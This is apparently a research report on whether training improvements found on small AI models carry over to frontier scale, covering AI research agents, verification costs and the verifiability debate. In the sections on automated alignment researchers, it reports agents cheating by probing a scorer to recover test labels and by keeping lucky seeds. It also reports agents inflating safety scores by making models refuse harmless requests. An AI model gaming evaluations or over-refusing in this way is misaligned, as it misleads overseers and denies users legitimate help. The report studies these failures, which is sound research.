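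*Kimi K2* describes how Moonshot used small training runs to make two design decisions. The first was whether to double the number of attention heads. Moonshot compared both options at four compute budgets from 1.2 × 10^20 to 9 × 10^20 FLOP, and doubling lowered the loss by 0.5% to 1.2%. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, training with 10% to 27% more compute would lower it by the same amount. Moonshot decided against doubling because it would have raised the compute needed to run the model by 83% at a context length of 128K tokens. The final training run used about 3,400 times as much compute as the largest of these tests. The second decision was the number of experts. In small runs, activating one expert in 8 took 1.69 times as much compute to reach the same loss as activating one in 48, and K2 activates one in 48.

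Outsiders cannot check whether those gains were still the same size in K2, because Moonshot did not train a second trillion-parameter model without them. The largest comparison in these reports between two models trained from scratch is MiniMax's test of sparse attention. Grok 4 used about 4,600 times as much compute as either model in that test. For a finished model, a developer can usually give only a combined figure. In its announcement of K3, Kimi claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, but this figure combines the effects of the new attention, the attention residuals, the larger number of experts, and better data and training recipes. Nobody outside the company can tell whether one of these changes contributed nothing or even did some harm.

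Company reports are good evidence that a change can work in a large model, since few developers would risk a run of that size on something they distrusted. They are also the best source on failures specific to scale, like exploding attention scores, because the companies had to diagnose them to finish their models. They are poor evidence of how often small-scale gains survive, because companies rarely write up ideas that fail in tests at increasing model sizes. Douglas agreed with Patel that published reports show smooth curves but leave out many others that tail off. MiniMax's failed sliding-window experiment became known partly by accident, because the company had left the code for it in the public release of M2 and users asked why the model didn't use it.

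## Improvements found by AI research agents

Sholto Douglas described researchers working through long lists of ideas and guessing which ones to scale. AI agents can now do much of that work. These are language models that write code, run experiments and use the results to choose what to try next, with little human help. An agent can run hundreds of experiments in a few days if each one needs little compute, so most agent searches use small models. That makes it even more important to know whether their results also apply to larger models.

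A long search also produces more lucky results. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes and none has any effect. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 35 would still appear to have one, half of them for the better, and the best would look about three standard deviations better than the baseline. An agent can also find changes that really work, but only because of some quirk of the test model or its data.

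### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, let an agent edit the training code of a small language model for two days. The system, which he called autoresearch, gave the agent about 630 lines of code to edit, a single number to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, as Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop*.

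The agent searched on a 12-layer model. Karpathy then applied its changes to a 24-layer model in nanochat, his public project for training small chat models. The project tracks the record for "time to GPT-2", which is how long eight H100 chips take to train a model that outscores GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the agent's changes cut the record from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Using time as a proxy for compute, that is an efficiency gain of about 1.12 times. Most of the gain came from training on less text, 8.7 tokens per parameter instead of 9.5.

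The improvement is unlikely to be luck. CORE scores are noisy, and three of seven runs with the previous record's recipe scored below GPT-2. But those seven runs averaged 0.257, while five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.269 despite shorter training. The difference is nearly four standard errors if both recipes are equally noisy. The agent had searched only at smaller scale, so the 24-layer runs tested its changes on a model it had not used to find them. These runs tested all 20 changes together, so some may contribute nothing.

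Both models are small. Because nanochat makes deeper models proportionally wider, the 24-layer model has roughly eight times as many parameters as the 12-layer one, and training it takes about 64 times the compute if the amount of text grows in proportion to the parameters. The record run used about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, which is less than a fifth of the compute for a 1.2-billion-parameter run in the re-test of Transformer modifications and a sixteen-millionth of the estimate for Grok 4. The leaderboard doesn't list a compute-equivalent gain for the 12-layer model, so the gain may have shrunk between 12 and 24 layers. If it was 1.20 at 12 layers and kept shrinking at the same rate, it would vanish after another 900-fold increase in compute.

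One nanochat setting, which no agent had chosen, did fail to carry over to a larger model. A batch size of 0.5 million tokens suited the 12-layer model, but Karpathy found that a 26-layer model did better with 1 million. Doubling the batch size and slightly shortening the training saved 5% of the time, about half of what the agent's 20 changes later saved. He then replaced the fixed value with a rule that calculates the batch size from the model's depth.

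Karpathy expects every frontier developer to use such agents. He describes a swarm of them tuning small models, after which "you promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". This amounts to a scaling ladder with agents working at the smallest scales. Kahn also quotes him on which problems suit this approach. They include any metric with a proxy that takes less compute to evaluate, "such as training a smaller network". It is still unclear how well results from smaller networks predict results at frontier scale.

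### What the nanoGPT speedrun measures

In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to take ideas from the nanoGPT speedrun, and the time needed to train a model to match GPT-2 fell to 1.65 hours. The speedrun is the public contest in which Muon first appeared. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the training time on eight H100 chips from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

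Four of those records credit an AI agent alongside a person. The agents improved how work was divided between chips, merged several steps of the loss calculation, made memory access more efficient, and adjusted the learning rate and the length of the training texts. One also noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. These are real improvements, but they look similar to other recent entries. The record doesn't include failed attempts or how much the people guided the agents.

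The contest measures speed at one model size on one kind of machine. A record that comes from a better learning method might also help a larger model, but one that comes from code suited to this model and these chips might not. Muon, an idea from the speedrun, worked in a trillion-parameter model, but only after Moonshot fixed problems with it.

Agents ran a much larger search on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the starting values and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The better agent reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The contest requires enough repeat runs to rule out a lucky seed, so the 2% improvement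 is probably real at this model size.

The agents were good at combining and tuning published methods, but neither improved on the baseline when the company required every idea to be new. They also made mistakes familiar from the optimizer benchmarks. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate, and so dropped promising methods too early, possibly including Shampoo and SOAP. One agent stopped runs before the learning rate had finished falling, when the ranking of two optimizers can still change. The agents also rarely checked whether earlier additions were still useful, and a round of removing components improved the record by about 20 steps.

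The search used about 14,000 chip-hours, roughly as much as 110 of the 1.2-billion-parameter runs in the re-test. The company did not try the winning recipe on a larger model, though a small part of that chip time would have been enough to do so.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Agents can do alignment research in the same way if a program can score the results. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents such a problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The problem simulates people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model takes the people's role and labels training examples, sometimes wrongly. The goal is for a strong model trained on these labels to outperform the weak one. In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chat replies was better.

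The metric is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 80% when trained on correct labels and 70% when trained on the teacher's labels, the PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, using a Qwen teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a Qwen student with 4 billion, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

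The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of many attempts on the same test. Some agents cheated. An agent could work out the correct label for a test question by changing its answer and watching the score. Another agent trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. The team disqualified the cheating it detected.

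Results on other kinds of data are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human result on code. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data. It raised the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical account as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested at that scale.

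The method that failed corrects the teacher's labels with the strong model's own opinion. It asks the untrained strong model which reply is better, several times and with the replies in both orders, and estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example. Bayes' rule combines the two. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, and the teacher, which is right 60% of the time on such examples, picks B. The chance that A is better is then

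0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 61%,

so the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model leans towards A by only 52%, the same formula gives 42%, and the teacher's label stands. (These percentages are invented.) On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The team suspects that it asked too crudely, because it let the model answer only "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

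This makes the result a poor test of scale. The model, data and training system all changed at once, and the method might have worked with a better way of asking. The method that failed on code had a similar weakness at the original size, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much worse on code than on mathematics. Wen and colleagues warn that ideas from small models might not work on large ones. They also expect small-model searches to miss good ideas, because approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones.

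### Ten alignment failures

The next study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used a search designed to make overfitting harder. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw scores on three to five benchmarks per behaviour, but not the test questions, and did not know about another benchmark that the team held back. A monitoring program checked their code before it ran and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

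For each benchmark, the metric is the share of the safety gap closed:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The two percentages are not comparable, because a value of 1 means perfect behaviour on the benchmark, while a PGR of 1 means only that the student did as well as it would have with correct labels. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over the benchmarks, which is pulled down by a poor result on any one of them. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has a geometric mean of zero, although its ordinary average is 53%.

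The table lists results that Chen, Wen and Kirchner published in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the paper. (The revised version drops "reliably" from the title, and its abstract describes general capability as "largely" preserved, where the first said "preserving".)

| Alignment failure | Model used in the search | Gap closed on that model | Larger model tested | Size ratio |
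|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen 2B | 96% | Qwen 4B | 2× |
| Deception | Gemma 2B | 82% | Gemma 9B | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Qwen 2B | 79% | Qwen 4B | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | 67% | Olmo 7B | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Olmo 7B | 60% | Phi 14B | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | 57% | Phi 14B | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | 41% | Phi 14B | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | 40% | Llama 8B | 2.7× |
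| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | 39% | Phi 14B | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2B | 26% | Qwen 4B | 2× |

When the team applied the methods to the larger models, all ten still improved the score on the held-back benchmark. In four cases the larger model also came from a different developer, which makes the test harder but mixes the effect of size with other differences. The largest increase in size, 4.7 times the parameters, is smaller than in Karpathy's test.

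The held-back benchmark was not completely independent, because the team had used it on the small model to choose among the leading methods for each failure. Petri is a better check because the team did not use it to make that choice. In Petri, one AI model acts out conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge model rates the responses. The methods did at least as well as the untrained larger models on Petri too.

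The team also tested agents that could see only one benchmark. For prompt injection (hidden instructions in a document or web page), the agents' method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark they saw. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on a third. For jailbreaks, three groups of agents each worked with a different benchmark, and the winning methods produced almost no improvement on average on the benchmarks their group had not seen. The model was the same size throughout, so a gain can fail to transfer to other benchmarks even without a change in scale.

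Even when methods are ranked on several benchmarks, moving from the middle of the ranking to the top may bring little improvement. For deception, Chen and colleagues ran the Petri test on methods from different places in the ranking. The untrained model scored 7.5 (lower is safer), a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the top method scored 5.7. The difference between the two methods was within the noise.

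### Searching on the large model itself

Agents can avoid the problem of transfer by searching directly on the model they are meant to improve. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The checkpoint had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. To save time, they let the agent create training data but not change the training method. The agent tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

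Anthropic calls the winning data roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison favors the agent because the agent had optimized for the same Petri test that produced the 65%, and because production training has to cover far more than ten failures. The team did not test whether the improvement lasts through further reinforcement learning.

The August result does not overturn the disappointing April result on Sonnet 4, because in April the team transferred a method from a small model to a production model, while in August the agent searched for its solution directly on the production model. Nobody tried the methods from the 2- to 7-billion-parameter models on Opus 4.8. The August study tested methods from smaller models only on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

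Direct searches take more compute as models grow. The team ran two more, on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each search used twelve agents with eight H100 chips apiece for a week, or about 16,000 chip-hours. The search on the 32-billion-parameter model produced 341 attempts at about 47 chip-hours each, compared with half a chip-hour of training per attempt in the main experiments.

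The agents in these searches found that they could easily score well by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt did this and reached 48 points, compared with 22 for the eventual winner. The team had expected this shortcut and rejected any attempt that measurably increased refusals of harmless requests.

In both fields, researchers could tell from a measurement that a result did not carry over. Karpathy could see from loss and training time that a batch size was wrong for the larger model, and the April team could see from a held-out score that its method did nothing for Sonnet 4. The two kinds of research were equally easy to check in this respect, but these alignment problems came with a score, and Anthropic acknowledges choosing a problem unusually well suited to automation. Chen and colleagues point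 out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new in frontier models or were too minor in weaker ones for anyone to measure. For such failures, an agent searching on small models would have no score to improve, and researchers testing on a larger model would have no score to compare.

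## What each level of checking costs and who can pay

Prime Intellect's two agents used about 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost around $42,000 at current rental prices, for 10,000 training runs on a small model. A single run at frontier scale costs billions. A developer who wants to know whether the agents' discoveries would help a frontier model has to decide how much to spend on testing them at larger scales.

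### What a training run costs

The H100 is an older chip that many developers still rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts its median advertised price in October at $3.53 an hour, well above what customers paid. By late November the rental price was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The costs below assume $3 per chip-hour, whatever chip the developer used.

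| Run | 6 × parameters × tokens (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below 10^27 | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model of Lourie and colleagues | 6 × 4 million × 170 million = 4 × 10^15 | 11.4 | under 1 | under $3 |
| 1.2B model of Zhao and colleagues | 6 × 1.2 billion × 23 billion = 1.7 × 10^20 | 6.8 | 128 | $384 |
| 3B model of Zhao and colleagues | 6 × 3 billion × 23 billion = 4.1 × 10^20 | 6.4 | about 1,150 | about $3,500 |
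| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 | 2.788 million | $8.4 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.4 | 30.84 million | $93 million |
| Grok 4 | estimated at 5 × 10^26 | 0.3 | about 420 million | $1.25 billion |
| Frontier run in 2026 | assumed to be 10^27 | 0 | about 830 million | $2.5 billion |

DeepSeek and Meta published the chip-hours for their models. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and test runs. Its model has 671 billion parameters, but the formula counts only the 37 billion that the model uses for each token.

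Training ran at 1.2 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, about a third of an H100's peak speed. At that rate, 10^18 FLOP cost about $2.50, the price used to estimate the last two rows. The 4-million-parameter model is too small to use a chip fully, so training it costs far more per operation. The 3-billion-parameter model took nine times as many chip-hours as the 1.2-billion-parameter one for 2.5 times the compute. The likely reason is that the three days of training cover all 60 billion tokens that Zhao and colleagues prepared for the larger models, although they compared those models after 23 billion.

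The frontier row is the least certain. Companies don't publish the compute of their largest runs, and Grok 4, from July 2025, is still the largest Epoch AI lists. If compute grew fivefold a year from there, it would reach 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, so 10^27 is a cautious round number. Reinforcement learning could raise the cost further because it uses chips less efficiently. In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning at most 20%.

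The largest customers, however, pay less than $3 per H100-hour. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from the equivalent of about 0.4 million H100s to 1.7 million. That is roughly $2 per H100-hour, which would reduce the $2.5 billion to about $1.7 billion.

### Three meanings of full verification

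Calling a gain "fully verified" can mean that a developer measured it in a paired comparison at frontier scale, that it kept its advantage on a scaling ladder, or that a released model uses it. These kinds of evidence differ enormously in cost and in what they show.

**A paired comparison at frontier scale** means training two full-size models that differ only in the change. The developer needs one of them anyway, so the extra cost is one run, or $2.5 billion. This is the only way to measure the difference directly at frontier scale, but it covers only one change or one bundle of changes. Testing ten changes separately would take ten extra runs. With three seeds for each model, as in the noise-floor runs of Zhao and colleagues, one comparison would take six runs and cost $15 billion. The comparison would also give only a difference in loss. To convert that into a compute-equivalent gain,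 the developer would have to estimate how the baseline improves with more compute than anyone has used.

None of the company reports described earlier contains such a comparison. The closest, MiniMax's test of sparse attention, would cost about $550,000 for the pair. A company may have done a larger comparison and kept it secret, but for $2.5 billion it could instead train about 4,500 pairs the size of MiniMax's. A second run would also take about 20 days on all of OpenAI's compute, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. During that time, OpenAI could neither serve customers nor do other research.

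Paired comparisons are much cheaper at the scale of an older frontier model. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 such runs a month. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost around $50 million at the price used here. The largest companies can therefore afford experiments at the scale of the 2023 frontier, although today's frontier runs use about 50 times as much compute.

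**A scaling ladder** can stop one or two orders of magnitude below the final run. If each step uses ten times the compute of the one before, the whole ladder uses about 1.11 times the compute of its largest run (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …). A ladder ending at 10^25 FLOP costs about $28 million, and one ending at 10^26 FLOP costs about $280 million. The developer needs one ladder for each change, plus a baseline ladder that many changes can share.

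Developers still have to extrapolate the last step to frontier scale, but the trend from a ladder gives them more to go on. Suppose a gain measures 1.5 at 10^25 FLOP and, as in the invented example from the start of the report, loses about a fifth of its value with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer who tested only at that size would expect a saving at 10^27 FLOP. A developer with a ladder would have measured 2.4, 1.9 and 1.5 on the last three steps and would expect about 0.95, a small loss. A ladder gives less protection against sudden failures, such as training that diverges only in the largest model.

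**Adoption in a released model** costs nothing extra, since the developer is training the model anyway. Other developers get this evidence free if the architecture is published. Adoption shows that the change did not ruin a large model, but not that it improved the model. The developer may have adopted it to make the model faster to run.

Even claims that a large model adopted a technique can be wrong. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V3 used hyper-connections and that PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, adopted the ReLU² activation. But DeepSeek-V3 has ordinary connections between its layers, and PaLM used SwiGLU, so neither model is evidence that the technique attributed to it works at large scale.

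### What companies spend on experiments

A company's budget for testing is much larger than the cost of its final runs suggests. Denain and Wu compared the two for three companies in March 2026, after the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their research spending to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
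|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research compute, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. Only part of this went to checking ideas. Some also went to synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models, and the companies have not disclosed the split.

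These shares are rough estimates. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu knew the total spending but estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's compute, assuming a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. The experiments' share of FLOP is probably smaller than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during research, while people fix errors or wait for the next job.

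By these figures, OpenAI could have trained a second version of every final model in 2024 with about 10% more research compute. The company could afford such paired comparisons, so if it ran none, it probably expected to learn more from smaller experiments. Its research budget has grown quickly, to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Spending too little on experiments can be expensive too. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Transformer reports that some observers suspect xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its competitors had found, though this is speculation.

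Companies behind the frontier might be able to skip some of the checking by learning from publications and rumours which ideas worked, or by training their models on the outputs of better ones. If so, final runs should make up a larger share of their spending. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for training. Z.ai does not clearly fit, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

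### Screening 100 ideas

An invented example shows why developers test in stages. Suppose researchers have 100 ideas, 10 of which would help at frontier scale. A small test passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. A mid-scale test passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones.

| Ideas remaining | Good | Bad | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 90 | 10% |
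| After the small test | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| After the small test, then the mid-scale test | 7.2 | 1.8 | 80% |
| After the mid-scale test alone | 9 | 9 | 50% |

Let the small test be a 1.2-billion-parameter run at $384 and the mid-scale test a run of 10^23 FLOP at $250,000. Testing in two stages then costs $38,400 for the 100 small runs and $6.5 million for the 26 larger ones. Testing all 100 ideas at mid scale costs $25 million, almost four times as much, and leaves more bad ideas among the survivors. (Both totals leave out the baseline runs.)

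The small test rejects two good ideas before they reach the mid-scale test. Testing every idea at mid scale finds 1.8 more good ideas for an extra $18.5 million, or about $10 million each. Whether they are worth that depends on the cost of the final run. An idea with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.05 would save about $120 million on a $2.5 billion run, so a frontier developer should be wary of relying on the small test. It could instead test every idea at mid scale and retest the 18 that pass for another $4.5 million, which would leave 8.1 good ideas and 0.9 bad ones.

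A developer training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would save only about $400,000 with the same idea. Even two-stage testing costs about $900,000 for each good idea it finds, so this developer would lose money unless it used the idea in several models. Thorough checking is therefore most profitable for the companies with the largest final training runs, regardless of who can afford it.

The example assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If bad ideas pass the small test because the baseline is badly tuned, and the researchers keep the same settings for the mid-scale test, many of them will pass again. If half of the 18 bad ideas did, only 44% of the final selection would be good. Repeating the mid-scale test would not help, since it would repeat the error.

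The result also depends on how many ideas are good at the start. Karpathy's agent kept 20 of the 700 changes it tried, or about 3%. If only 3 of the 100 ideas were good, the same two tests would leave about four, barely half of them good. Agents that produce many weak ideas therefore increase the need for larger tests.

### Who can afford each check

| Check | Approximate cost | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
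| 256 settings for a 4-million-parameter model | under $770 | One researcher |
| 19 modifications at 1.2 billion parameters, with repeats of the baseline and two of the methods | $10,000 | A university group |
| One matched pair at 10^23 FLOP | $500,000 | A well-funded institute or a smaller AI company |
| Two ladders up to 10^25 FLOP | $56 million | A large AI company |
| Two ladders up to 10^26 FLOP | $560 million | A few frontier developers |
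| One extra run at 10^27 FLOP | $2.5 billion | The same few, at the expense of other research |

Researchers at a rich company can still have a small budget. Zhao and colleagues work at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, but write that their study's budget could not cover eight more runs at 1.2 billion parameters. Those runs would have cost about $3,000 and let them test every nominal improvement with three seeds, which they did only for QK-Norm and Softpick.

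MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Two ladders to 10^25 FLOP would have cost 40% of that. But MiniMax has little reason to test at that size because its models use less compute. A ladder that stops at 10^23 FLOP may be close enough for its purposes.

Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, according to the same data, so an extra run at 10^27 FLOP would have taken about 60% of that year's research compute budget. Budgets have since grown. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent that amount in the first half of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and the extra run would take 5% of that.

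Few organisations have trained anything at these sizes. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10^26 FLOP, and if the trend continues, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. More organisations can reach the level below. For example, Epoch AI estimates that a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Is checking becoming more accessible?

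An experiment of a fixed size should get cheaper over time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the same experiment would cost about a seventh as much after five years.

But frontier compute grows fivefold a year, far faster than chips improve. A researcher with a fixed budget can run larger experiments each year but still falls behind the frontier by a factor of 3.4 annually. Continuing to test at 1% of frontier compute takes about 3.5 times as much money each year. If these trends continue, the equivalent of today's $25 million test will cost about $300 million in two years.

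Better hardware has not recently lowered costs for people who rent chips. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left. The newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November, more than three times the price of an H100 for a little over twice the speed at the same numerical precision.

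Epoch AI estimates that, despite the shortage, the five frontier developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's chip supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, cloud services and other AI products, so it is not available for research. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been increasing their share. Anthropic's plans include its own data centers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

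Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do more to widen access. The best open-weight model trailed the best closed models by six to seven months on cybersecurity in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Several of these developers also publish detailed technical reports.

A model can be only months behind the frontier in ability but years behind in training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2 came out in the same month as Grok 4 but used about 170 times less training compute, a gap equal to about three years of growth in frontier compute at the usual rate. Open-weight developers can therefore show what works in a strong model without showing what works at frontier compute. Their access to chips may also get worse. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that US limits on advanced computing could delay the next models from Z.ai and Moonshot.

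Open research projects publish more of the process. The nonprofit institute Ai2 releases the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models, and Marin, a project that began at Stanford, plans and records its experiments in public, including failed ones. Outsiders can use these records to see what a change did during training, and start their own tests from a published checkpoint instead of paying for the whole run. The training runs are still small by frontier standards. OLMo 2 32B, from 2025, has 32 billion parameters. Training it on about 6 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $3 million.

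Frontier companies have the results that outsiders most need but usually keep them private. If one of them spends $28 million on a ladder and finds that a promising change stops working at 10^25 FLOP, a competitor can learn this only through a leak or by paying for the same test. Publishing the result would inform people who could never afford the experiment, but it would also save the competitor the cost of running it.

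## Whether the cost of scale narrows the verifiability gap

The verifiability gap is the claimed difference in how easily results in capabilities research and alignment research can be checked. Capabilities results are thought to be easier to check, so many people expect AI systems to speed up capabilities research first. The cost of testing at scale is a reason to doubt that the gap is as wide as they think. Outsiders also may never learn how a promising change did in a company's larger tests.

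### Where the claim comes from

Carlsmith sorts research into three domains by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" domains, researchers measure success with a precise metric such as loss. In normal science, such as biology or physics, they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they keep correcting these judgments through further experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people can do little except think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing.

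Carlsmith puts part of capabilities research under number-go-up and part under normal science, because it also requires hypotheses, interpretation and a sense of which experiments are worth running. Alignment research spans both of these domains and a third, conceptual research. Lowering a model's measured rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is a number-go-up task, and most experimental alignment work resembles normal science. Threat models, overall strategies and proposals that nobody can test yet are conceptual. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating the experimental work and worries mainly about the conceptual work.

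Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, are more pessimistic in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack such criteria and whose results experts may disagree about. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, like deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The researchers worry about those that people systematically misjudge, and argue that alignment research is full of them.

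One of these tasks is deciding what a measurement means. Researchers can't safely test a powerful AI system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they use proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about the powerful system.

Another is combining many pieces of evidence into one estimate of risk. Suppose that ten papers each have a 20% chance of wrongly finding a new model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that invalidates them all, the chance is at least 10%. (The numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues use a similar case of ten papers with a shared assumption.)

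They consider fuzzy tasks less common in capabilities research because its targets are generally easy to measure. Researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. That is a fair description of work on small models. At frontier scale, one turn of the loop costs billions of dollars and can take three months or more, going by the length of current training runs in Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

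### The objection

An argument against the gap can start from that difference:

1. Improvements found in small models often shrink, vanish or reverse in larger ones.
2. Only a test at frontier scale can settle whether an improvement helps a frontier model.
3. Few organisations can run such a test, and even they cannot run one for every idea.
4. Most capabilities ideas therefore remain unverified, and capabilities research is less verifiable than people claim.

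Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. The forum essay *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* comes closest. It points out that machine learning researchers cannot wait for the next frontier run to learn whether a technique works, so they rely on proxies that are easier to check and that an AI researcher could learn to exploit. It also says the important question about progress is "which line went up". But it concludes that AI companies have a strong commercial reason to solve these evaluation problems, and that their solutions may also help safety research. It accepts that machine learning may be easier to evaluate than most fields, and that safety research has an end goal that is unusually hard to verify.

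Others have made parts of this argument. Sholto Douglas said that changes which help small models can hurt large ones, and forum commenters make the same point, often based on rumours. A better-known objection is that the same costs limit the speed of progress. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected the compute needed for experiments to hold back progress even if AI labour became abundant, though they still thought progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. Speed is a separate question from reliability, because a slow test can still be reliable.

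### What a small test is worth

Results from small models are sometimes misleading, but it is unknown how often scale is the reason. Noise, poor tuning or faulty reimplementation could explain many of the disappointing results in the re-tests and optimizer benchmarks, and researchers can fix those problems on small models with little compute.

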